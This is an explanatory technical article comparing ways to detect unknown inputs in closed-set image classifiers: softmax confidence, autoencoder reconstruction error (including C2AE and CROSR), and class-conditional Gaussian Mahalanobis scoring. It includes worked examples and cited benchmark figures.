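# Detecting unknown inputs in closed-set image classifiers: reconstruction error versus density-based scoring

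## Why a closed-set classifier assigns unknown inputs to known classes

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers set the list when they collect labelled training examples, and the classes on it are the known classes. A classifier that can return only these classes is a closed-set classifier. Many things a picture could show are not on the list. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that the ImageNet challenge uses the same 1,000 classes in training and testing, while the WordNet hierarchy contains more than 100,000 concepts. A picture that belongs to none of the known classes is an unknown input, which many papers call out-of-distribution, or OOD.

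Open-set recognition is the task of labelling images from known classes correctly while rejecting unknown inputs. It overlaps heavily with out-of-distribution detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) argues that these fields grew up separately despite sharing most of their ideas, and that they differ mainly in how they test. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas out-of-distribution researchers usually take the unknown inputs from a second dataset.

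### From image to label

The layers of the network turn the pixels into a vector of features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class and adds an offset. The result is one number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

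The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability as the label. The formula assigns no probability to "none of these". At best, $p_k$ estimates the probability that the image belongs to class $k$, assuming it belongs to one of the $K$ classes.

Suppose a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks is shown an airplane and produces logits of 1, 0 and 6 for the three classes. The exponentials are about 2.7, 1 and 403.4, so "truck" gets 99.1% of the total, "cat" 0.7% and "dog" 0.2%. An airplane has bare metal and straight edges, which are good evidence for a truck when the only alternatives are cats and dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which a classifier trained only on cats and dogs confidently labels an airplane as one of them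 because the image happens to contain a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Training does not prevent this, because the loss rewards a high probability for the correct known class and is never computed on airplanes.

The softmax also discards information because it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (−99, −100, −94) give "truck" the same 99.1% as (1, 0, 6). Even if an airplane image produced low logits for every class, as one might hope, the probabilities would not show it. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling (1, 0, 6) to (2, 0, 12) raises "truck" to 99.995%.

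### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks produce larger logits as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) for networks built on the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$.

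In the proof, an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, so it moves along a ray. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, and the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the largest softmax probability tends to 1. (With $a = 0$, doubling the input doubles the logits, which gives the increase from 99.1% to 99.995% above.) The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided only that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. It is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

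Hein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a limited range and no real image can lie arbitrarily far out. They therefore scaled up random noise until the network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. When they then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the inputs still received a probability above 95% on each of the four datasets tested. High confidence far from the training data can therefore also occur within the valid pixel range, though these inputs were rather artificial.

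The softmax alone does not explain high confidence on unknown inputs. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which use the same softmax but give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data. This happens because their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples.

### Scores and thresholds

To reject unknown inputs, a system needs a score $S(x)$, defined here to be higher for less familiar inputs, and a threshold $\tau$. It rejects an input as unknown if $S(x)$ exceeds $\tau$ and otherwise returns the classifier's label. The simplest score comes from the softmax. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a lower maximum making the input more suspect. If $S(x) = 1 - \max_k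 p_k$, the airplane above scores 0.009, so the system would accept it at almost any sensible threshold.

Developers rarely know which unknown inputs will turn up, so they have to set the threshold $\tau$ on known data. They score known images held out of training and set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of those scores. Benchmarks often do otherwise. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that the usual evaluation treats each pairing of a known and an unknown dataset as a separate problem with its own threshold, while a deployed system has only one. They recommend fixing a single threshold, either on known data or on a separate set of unknown images not used in the final test.

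FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that such a threshold lets in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, puts it this way, with $\tau_{95}$ for the 95th percentile of the known scores:

$$\text{FPR95} = \Pr(S \le \tau_{95} \mid \text{unknown})$$

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, with known images counted as the positives, and lower is better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers count unknown images as the positives instead. In those papers, FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly rejected as unknown when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

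AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input has a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates known and unknown inputs perfectly.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. Suppose that, of 20 known images, eighteen score between 1 and 18, one scores 50 and one scores 60. To accept 95% of them, or 19 images, the threshold must be 50. Of ten unknown images, six score in the twenties and four score above 70. Each of the six outscores 18 of the known images, and each of the four outscores all 20. The unknown image therefore has the higher score in 6 × 18 + 4 × 20 = 188 of the 200 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. But the six in the twenties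 fall below the threshold and are accepted as known, so the FPR95 is 60%. The threshold is this high because of the two known images that score 50 and 60, which barely affect the AUROC because they are only a tenth of the known images.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and used its maximum softmax probability to detect images from SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.850 and the FPR95 was 78.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the same score, on another CIFAR-10 classifier. With the threshold set to reject 5% of known images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of animals and objects) and 11.4% from the scene dataset LSUN. It accepted 50.9% from SVHN, even though its AUROC there was 0.899, which many readers would consider good.

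Neither measure reflects whether the classifier labels the known images correctly, so open-set researchers often report the macro F1, which does. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of images given that label that belong to the class, recall ($R$) is the share of the class's images that receive the label, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. The macro F1 averages these scores, weighting each class equally. If the system labels 90 of 100 trucks "truck", rejects the other ten, and also labels 30 airplanes "truck", precision is 90/120, recall is 90/100, and the F1 for trucks is 0.82, compared with 0.95 without the airplanes.

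Papers disagree on whether "unknown" should count as one more class in the average. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) includes it. *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021) leaves it out because correct rejections would otherwise count as successes for a class that had no training examples. Palechor and colleagues object, more basically, that researchers commonly pick a separate threshold for each class and even tune it on the test images. They prefer a curve that plots, for one threshold at a time, the share of known images accepted with the right label against the share of unknown images accepted.

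### What counts as unknown

The airplane has no correct label on the list, but a blurred photograph of a dog does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, say the classifier should still label the photograph "dog". Researchers call a change in the classes semantic shift, and a change only in how the known classes look covariate shift. A score that reacts to anything unusual will reject the blurred dog along with the airplane. An operator might welcome rejecting the dog, but open-set recognition treats it as an error.

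A softmax score can mislabel some images of known classes as unknown because they are ambiguous. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the probability should split between the two labels, and the largest one will be low. Li and colleagues collected ImageNet images that human annotators had given several labels and tried to distinguish them from images of unknown classes. Scores based on the logits reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

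A classifier can also mislabel a known input, such as by labeling a dog "cat". Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting these errors and detecting unknown inputs as separate tasks, but they use the same score for both: the largest class probability. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this probability averaged 80% on misclassified known images and 72% on scenes from an unrelated dataset. A low value is a reason to distrust the label, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the input is unknown or is a known input that was misclassified.

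Unknown inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the known classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, a new breed is a near unknown, while random noise or a photograph of a texture is a far one. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near unknowns as images that differ from the known ones only in class, and far unknowns as images that also differ in general appearance. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far.

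The distinction depends on the list of known classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) replaces human judgement with distances between datasets, measured in the features of CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. By this measure, SVHN is at a middle distance from the CIFAR datasets but far from Tiny ImageNet.

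Near unknowns should be harder to detect than far ones, and often they are. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC for maximum softmax probability of 0.760 on near unknowns and 0.852 on far ones. Part of that gap is built in, because for ImageNet they sorted the unknown datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they sorted by content, and the AUROC was slightly higher on near unknowns (0.803) than on far ones (0.778). A score that works on new kinds of object may therefore not work on house numbers.

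Open-set papers often describe the difficulty of a test by its openness, which only counts classes:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number that appear in testing, and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the system must recognise. With six known and four unknown classes, openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%, and with no unknown classes it is zero. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) lists the openness of the standard tests together with the AUROC of a plain softmax score.

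| Test | Known / unknown classes | Openness | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 13.39% | 0.978 |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 13.39% | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.39% | 0.677 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.33% | 0.816 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.86% | 0.805 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57.35% | 0.577 |

Openness predicts these results poorly. Three tests with identical openness range from nearly perfect to not much better than chance, and CIFAR+50, which has the highest openness, is easier than CIFAR-10. The two "plus" tests take their known classes from CIFAR-10 and their unknown classes from CIFAR-100. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) defines openness the same way and cautions that visual similarity between known and unknown classes also matters. In these results, similarity seems to matter more than openness.

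### Why look beyond the softmax

Maximum softmax probability is a better score than the airplane example suggests. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the largest probability averaged 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against unrelated scenes, it was 0.95. Li and colleagues severely criticize the whole approach, but they concede that this simple score remains competitive with much more elaborate ones.

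Thresholding the maximum softmax probability still accepts many unknown inputs. With ImageNet as the known data, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with this score and three others computed from the logits. The average FPR95, the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, was above 60%. They argue that such scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, which differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. In the cat-and-dog photograph, the only uncertainty is over which known label to choose, whereas the airplane clearly resembles one known class but may not belong to any. Adjusting the softmax does not obviously help. Hein and colleagues note that dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, cannot expose the far-away inputs of their theorem, because gaps between logits that grow without limit still do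 so after division.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a second source of evidence in their original paper. They attached a decoder to a digit classifier, trained it to reconstruct the input image, and trained another small network to classify the input as normal or abnormal from the result. Across five kinds of unknown input, the average AUROC rose from 0.93 with the softmax score to 1.00 with the added network, rounded to two places. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the added network, which was trained on artificially distorted digits as examples of abnormal input, while the softmax score used no such examples. But the result showed that a network can contain usable evidence that an input is unfamiliar even when its class probabilities don't reflect it.

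Two signals for detecting unknown inputs can be fitted using only images from the known classes. Reconstruction error uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder is trained on the known classes, and the error is the distance between an image and its rebuilt copy. Density-based scoring fits a Gaussian distribution to the classifier's features for each known class and rejects images whose features are improbable under all of these distributions. This can work only if the features of unknown images differ from those of known images.

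## Reconstruction error as a measure of unfamiliarity

An autoencoder has two parts, an encoder network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into the latent code $z = f(x)$, and a decoder network $g$ that turns the code into the rebuilt image $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to minimise the average squared difference between the $n$ training images and their rebuilt versions:

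$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - g(f(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

No labels appear in this loss, because each image serves as its own target. Once training ends, the same quantity for a single new image, its reconstruction error, serves as the score:

$$S(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) lists reconstruction error among the earliest and most common ways of finding anomalies with neural networks. Some methods compute it by adding up the absolute differences between the pixels of the input and its reconstruction, instead of the squared differences.

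### What the bottleneck is for

An autoencoder that copies every image perfectly has zero training loss, but it is useless for detecting unknown images because its error on them is also zero. The architecture allows this if the code has as many numbers as the image has pixels. Developers therefore usually add a bottleneck by making the code much shorter than the image.

Suppose images have two pixels, and in every known image the two are equally bright. A code of one number, the average brightness, is enough to rebuild a known image such as (0.6, 0.6) exactly. For the unknown image (0.9, 0.1), the code is 0.5, the rebuilt image is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. With a code of two numbers, the network could store both pixels, so both images would have zero error.

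Photographs may behave similarly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes the manifold assumption, which holds that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface changes attributes such as pose, colour and shape. If the autoencoder learns this surface for the known classes, a large error indicates that an image lies off it.

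An autoencoder that can copy its input does not necessarily learn to do so. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed the bottleneck either by making the code at least as long as the image or by adding skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder around the code. With CIFAR photographs as the known data and SVHN house numbers as the unknown data, an ordinary autoencoder with a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.686. A longer code made almost no difference (0.692), while skip connections with a short code raised the AUROC to 0.816. With pictures of clothing as known and MNIST digits as unknown, skip connections lowered it from 0.986 to 0.912. Perfect copying would have given 0.5, and none of these ordinary autoencoders came close. However, Yong and Brintrup trained the image networks for only 20 passes over the data,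 and longer training might bring such networks closer to copying.

A code can also be too short. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) treated the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 as known and the other seven as unknown. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. They attribute this to a very short code losing variation specific to one known class, which gives some known images large errors. The best length therefore depends on the data, and a developer who has no unknown images cannot choose it by AUROC.

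### The argument for the score

The case for using reconstruction error to reject unknown inputs has four steps:

1. The autoencoder reconstructs images of the known classes well.
2. Its latent code has room only for the kinds of variation that known images share.
3. It therefore reconstructs unknown images badly.
4. One threshold on the error therefore separates known from unknown images.

Training enforces only the first step, and only for the training images. Developers can use held-out images to check whether that step also holds for new images of the known classes.

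The bottleneck encourages the second step but does not guarantee it. Any code that preserves the pixels lowers the loss, and an efficient code for cats, dogs and trucks may consist of general features, such as edges and patches of colour, that would also describe an airplane.

Nothing in the loss enforces the third step. The CMS Collaboration (2025) makes this point in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, about autoencoders used to detect unusual sprays of particles at CERN. Training lowers the error on familiar examples but does not constrain it anywhere else, so the region of low error can extend well beyond the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) reports, as its main finding, that this happens in practice.

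The last step does not follow from the third alone, because known images also differ in how hard they are to reconstruct. Suppose a known truck on an empty road has an error of 20, a known truck in front of foliage has an error of 60, and an unknown airplane in a clear sky has an error of 40. The airplane's error is twice that of the equally plain truck image, but any threshold that accepts both trucks also accepts the airplane. Pixel distance adds further noise. Salehi and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is enough to produce a large error even when the autoencoder reconstructs known images perfectly.

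### Error, likelihood and confidence

Reconstruction error is not a probability. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, specifically warns against treating it as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. A variational autoencoder (VAE) comes closer to providing one. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, instead of a single code, and its loss for an image is the average over that distribution of

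$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - g(z) \rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's distribution over codes is from a standard Gaussian. Up to a constant, the whole loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, the negative log-likelihood of the image under the model. In the two-pixel example, suppose known images always have medium brightness. A nearly black image with equal pixels still has zero reconstruction error in a plain autoencoder, because the error doesn't depend on how unusual the code is. In a VAE, the divergence term penalizes the unusual code.

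The CMS Collaboration describes another route from error to probability, the normalised autoencoder, which defines

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-S(x)}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-S(x')}\,dx'$$

Once a network is trained, $\Omega$ is a constant, so $p(x)$ ranks images exactly as the plain error does. Training differs because maximising the likelihood means minimising $S(x) + \log \Omega$ rather than $S(x)$ alone. $\Omega$ grows whenever the error falls anywhere, so a network that copies everything incurs the largest possible penalty. Computing $\Omega$ directly is infeasible, so training has to repeatedly draw samples from the model's own distribution and raise the error on them, which is slow and can be unstable. An ordinary autoencoder is trained without the $\log \Omega$ term, so its low error on an image does not guarantee that the image is probable.

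Reconstruction error also differs from a classifier's confidence because it does not compare the known classes with one another. A classifier may assign low confidence to a photograph of a cat beside a dog even though its reconstruction error is small, while the airplane it labeled a truck with high softmax confidence may have a large error. But reconstruction error does not provide a label, so an open-set system still needs a classifier to label the images it accepts.

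### What the score gains and loses by ignoring labels

An autoencoder can learn from unlabelled images, which are usually cheaper to collect. Its training also pushes it to encode details that a classifier can ignore. Wings don't help a classifier tell cats, dogs and trucks apart, but an autoencoder that leaves out a large pair of wings gets many pixels wrong. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) make a similar case in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, arguing that supervised training emphasises features that separate the known classes from each other, which may not separate them from unknown classes.

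Without labels, however, the score cannot separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones. A pixel of background counts as much as a pixel of the animal, so a dog on an unusual carpet may have a larger error than an unknown animal on grass. The autoencoder must also reconstruct images from all the known classes. *BoRAD* (2026), a study of industrial defect detection, argues that pooling many categories encourages near-copying, since the network must reproduce a much broader range of images. *Class Anchor Clustering* cites two earlier studies that found reconstruction error alone unsuitable for recognising new classes.

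### C2AE: reconstruction under a class label

C2AE, the class-conditioned autoencoder of Oza and Patel, makes use of the class labels. Oza and Patel first train an ordinary classifier on the known classes, then freeze its encoder so that adding the detector cannot change the classifier's predictions. The latent code $z$ therefore consists of features learned to distinguish the known classes, not to reconstruct images.

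The decoder receives this code together with a class vector, which has +1 in the position of one class and −1 everywhere else. With cats, dogs and trucks, the vector for "dog" is (−1, +1, −1). Two small networks of one layer each turn the vector for class $j$ into a scale $\gamma_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$, which modify the code number by number:

$$z_j = \gamma_j \odot z + \beta_j$$

For an image $x$ of class $y$, training then minimises

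$$\alpha \lVert x - g(z_y) \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha) \lVert x' - g(z_j) \rVert_1, \qquad j \neq y$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute differences, $j$ is a wrong class chosen at random, and $x'$ is a random training image from a class other than $y$. Oza and Patel set $\alpha$ to 0.9.

They describe the second term as teaching the decoder to reconstruct badly under a wrong class, but it literally rewards an output that resembles a different image, $x'$. As *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out, maximising the error directly can make training unstable because the error has no upper limit. Because the decoder cannot predict which image $x'$ will be, its best output is roughly the pixel-by-pixel median of the candidates, presumably a blur.

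At test time, the system encodes the image once and decodes it once for each of the $k$ known classes. It takes the smallest of the $k$ errors as the score and rejects the image if the score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the airplane has errors of 0.30 under "cat", 0.28 under "dog" and 0.17 under "truck", and the threshold is 0.14. The smallest error, 0.17, exceeds the threshold, so the system rejects the airplane. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each image would need 1,000 passes through the decoder, and Oza and Patel acknowledge the added computation.

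The method assumes that no class vector fits an unknown image, so every reconstruction should be bad. But the only mismatches the decoder was trained on were known images paired with wrong labels, so it never learned to reconstruct unknown images badly. An airplane whose features resemble a truck's will probably come out looking like a truck under the "truck" vector. Rejection then depends on the airplane differing from that output by more than real trucks differ from their own reconstructions. This assumption is more specific than the original one, but it is still not guaranteed to hold.

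Taking the minimum error over all classes also lets misclassified known inputs through. If the classifier calls a dog "cat", the error under "dog" is still small, so the system accepts the image and returns "cat". *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which adapts C2AE to sound recordings, uses only the error under the predicted class. This needs one decoder pass instead of $k$ and catches some of the misclassified inputs, but it wrongly reports them as unknown. The paper also replaces the random target $x'$ with silence.

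### Setting the threshold from the tails

Oza and Patel choose the threshold using two sets of errors, which they compute on the training images: errors under the right class and errors under a wrong one. The wrong-class errors stand in for those of unknown images. A sensible threshold lies where the largest right-class errors overlap with the smallest wrong-class errors, and few examples fall there. Extreme value theory helps because it describes the tails of distributions without requiring the shape of the rest. For a wide class of distributions, if $u$ is high enough, the amount by which an error $r$ exceeds $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

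$$\Pr(r - u \le w \mid r > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\zeta w}{\mu}\right)^{-1/\zeta}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the scale of the tail and $\zeta$ its heaviness. When $\zeta = 0$, the right-hand side becomes $1 - e^{-w/\mu}$. Oza and Patel fit one such distribution to the upper tail of the right-class errors and, after reversing the sign, another to the lower tail of the wrong-class errors. They then search for the threshold $\tau$ that minimises the probability of a mistake,

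$$(1 - p_u)\Pr(r_{\text{right}} > \tau) + p_u \Pr(r_{\text{wrong}} < \tau)$$

where $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs.

For example, suppose 10% of right-class errors exceed 0.10, 10% of wrong-class errors fall below 0.18, and both tails have $\zeta = 0$ and $\mu = 0.02$. At $\tau = 0.14$, $e^{-2}$ (13.5%) of each tail is on the wrong side of the threshold, which is 1.35% of each set. If half of all inputs are unknown, 0.14 is the best threshold. If only a tenth are unknown, the best threshold rises to about 0.162, because most mistakes at 0.14 would then be known images wrongly rejected.

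This threshold, unlike one set at the 95th percentile of known scores, depends on a guess about how common unknown inputs are. It also depends on wrong-class errors being a fair substitute for the errors of unknown images. Oza and Patel show histograms in which the substitution works well for SVHN, but the known and unknown classes in that dataset are all digits.

### How well C2AE worked

The main experiment used the six standard open-set tests, with AUROC averaged over five random splits into known and unknown classes. The strongest earlier method in the comparison trained the classifier with an extra class of generated images that resemble known ones but belong to no known class. On MNIST, where that method already scored 0.988, C2AE scored 0.989. On the photographs of objects, Oza and Patel reported very large improvements, but *Class Anchor Clustering*, published a year later, lists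 much lower figures for C2AE on the same tests.

| Test | Generated images | C2AE, as Oza and Patel report it | C2AE, as *Class Anchor Clustering* lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.699 | 0.895 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.838 | 0.955 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.827 | 0.937 | 0.803 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.748 | 0.581 |

C2AE was far ahead of every other method in the original figures but about level with a plain softmax score in the later ones, so it would be unwise to rely much on the original figures for objects.

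In a second experiment, Oza and Patel used face photographs, with 12 people who had more than 50 pictures each as the known classes. At test time they added between 18 and 5,705 unknown people, which raised openness to as much as 93%. C2AE's F-measure stayed fairly stable as openness grew, while the F-measure of DOC, a classifier with a different output layer, dropped sharply once openness passed 50%.

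They also tested the method on the faces by adding one component at a time. Rejecting images with a softmax probability below 0.5 did worst. Adding a decoder trained only to reconstruct well, with a rule-of-thumb threshold based on the largest training error, helped at low openness, but performance fell quickly as openness increased. Training with wrong classes made performance much more stable, and the extreme-value threshold improved it further. Setting $p_u$ to half the openness, instead of a fixed 0.5, helped only marginally, so little is lost by using the fixed value in practice, where the openness would be unknown.

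The step that added wrong-class training also replaced the rule-of-thumb threshold. Because the F-measure depends on the threshold, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain in F-measure came from better scores and how much from a better threshold.

Later work also strengthened the baseline that any such method has to beat. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained plain classifiers for longer, with label smoothing and more heavily altered copies of the training images. They used the largest logit as the score, which keeps the overall level that the softmax discards. This approach beat the best published results on four of the six standard tests. Across methods and datasets, AUROC also had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the known classes. Oza and Patel had copied their softmax figures from an earlier paper, so part of C2AE's reported lead probably reflects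 a weakly trained classifier.

### CROSR: using the code instead of the error

Yoshihashi and colleagues use reconstruction differently in their method, CROSR. They train one network to both classify and reconstruct, with equal weight on the two losses. The network produces the usual class outputs $y$ and a latent code $z$, which combines short codes of 32 numbers from several depths. CROSR needs the decoder only during training. At test time, it joins $y$ and $z$ into one vector and measures the distance from that vector to the mean vector of each known class. A Weibull distribution, another tool of extreme value theory, converts each distance into a degree of belonging to the class. Yoshihashi and colleagues usually fitted this distribution to the 20 most extreme distances among each class's training images.

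The fair comparison is with Openmax, an earlier method that does the same with $y$ alone. On CIFAR-10, with cropped ImageNet pictures as unknown inputs, a plain network with Openmax had a macro F1 of 0.660, counting "unknown" as a class. Training the network to also reconstruct its input gave 0.655, and adding the code to the distance raised this to 0.721. With DenseNet, a stronger network, the three scores were 0.696, 0.729 and 0.733. The improvement therefore came from the code in the plain network and almost entirely from the joint training in DenseNet. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed in either network.

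How the system models the combined vector also makes a large difference. CROSR's distance treats all directions around a class mean alike. Yoshihashi and colleagues tried replacing it with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. F1 rose from 0.827 to 0.976 when the unknown inputs were MNIST digits with superimposed noise, but fell from 0.793 to 0.702 when they were handwritten characters from other alphabets.

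## Likelihood under class-conditional Gaussian models

CROSR's distance to a class mean gives a deviation the same weight in every direction, although features vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that among training images of trucks, one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. An image that differs from the average truck by 10 in the first feature is ordinary, while one that differs by 5 in the second is very unusual. The squared distance is 100 for the ordinary image and 25 for the unusual one. Dividing each squared deviation by the variance of its feature gives 1 and 25, which correctly ranks the second image as more unusual.

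The corrected quantity is the Mahalanobis distance, here always squared. Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* to score the features of an ordinary trained classifier. They modeled each known class as a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve defined by its mean and covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

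### The procedure

1. Run all $N$ training images through the trained classifier and record the features $\phi(x)$ of each, a vector of $d$ numbers.
2. Compute the mean of each class $k$ from its $N_k$ images:
$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\phi(x_i)$$
3. Pool the deviations from these means into one shared covariance matrix:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_k)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_k)^\top$$
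4. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to every class and take the smallest as the score:
$$D_k(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_k), \qquad S(x)=\min_k D_k(x)$$
5. Reject the image as unknown if $S(x)>\tau$. Otherwise return the classifier's label.

The classifier needs no retraining, and a new image needs only one pass through the network. Step 3 measures each image's deviation from the mean of its own class, so differences between classes do not inflate the covariance.

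If the features of every class were Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the distance from an image to its own class mean would average $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For the 512 features of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used, the average would be 512 and the standard deviation 32, and 95% of known images would have a distance below about 566. In practice, developers set $\tau$ on held-out known images, as they do for other scores.

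### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model with a classical result about linear discriminant analysis. If the features of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, their density is

$$p(\phi \mid k) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\,e^{-D_k/2}$$

Expanding the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac12 D_k = -\tfrac12\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi - \tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

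Bayes' rule multiplies each density by $\pi_k$, the share of images in class $k$, and divides by the total over all classes. The term $-\tfrac12\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ and the factor in front of the exponential are the same for every class, so they cancel. What remains is

$$P(k \mid \phi) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top\phi+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top\phi+b_j}}, \qquad w_k=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \quad b_k=-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k$$

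This is exactly the form of a classifier's final layer followed by a softmax.

The term that cancels in the softmax makes the density fall far from all the classes. For example, suppose two equally common classes have a single feature with variance 1 and means at 0 and 4. For an input at 4, the mean of the second class, the softmax gives that class a probability of 99.97%. For an input at 10, the gap between the logits grows from 8 to 32, so the probability is even closer to 1. But the squared distance to the nearest mean rises from 0 to 36, and the density is about 66 million times lower than at 4.

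### Why a softmax does not imply Gaussian features

The derivation does not work in reverse. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, gives a counterexample in which each of two classes produces counts from a Poisson distribution, with a different average for each class. The class probabilities have exactly the softmax form, though nothing in the data is Gaussian. More generally, any class densities of the form

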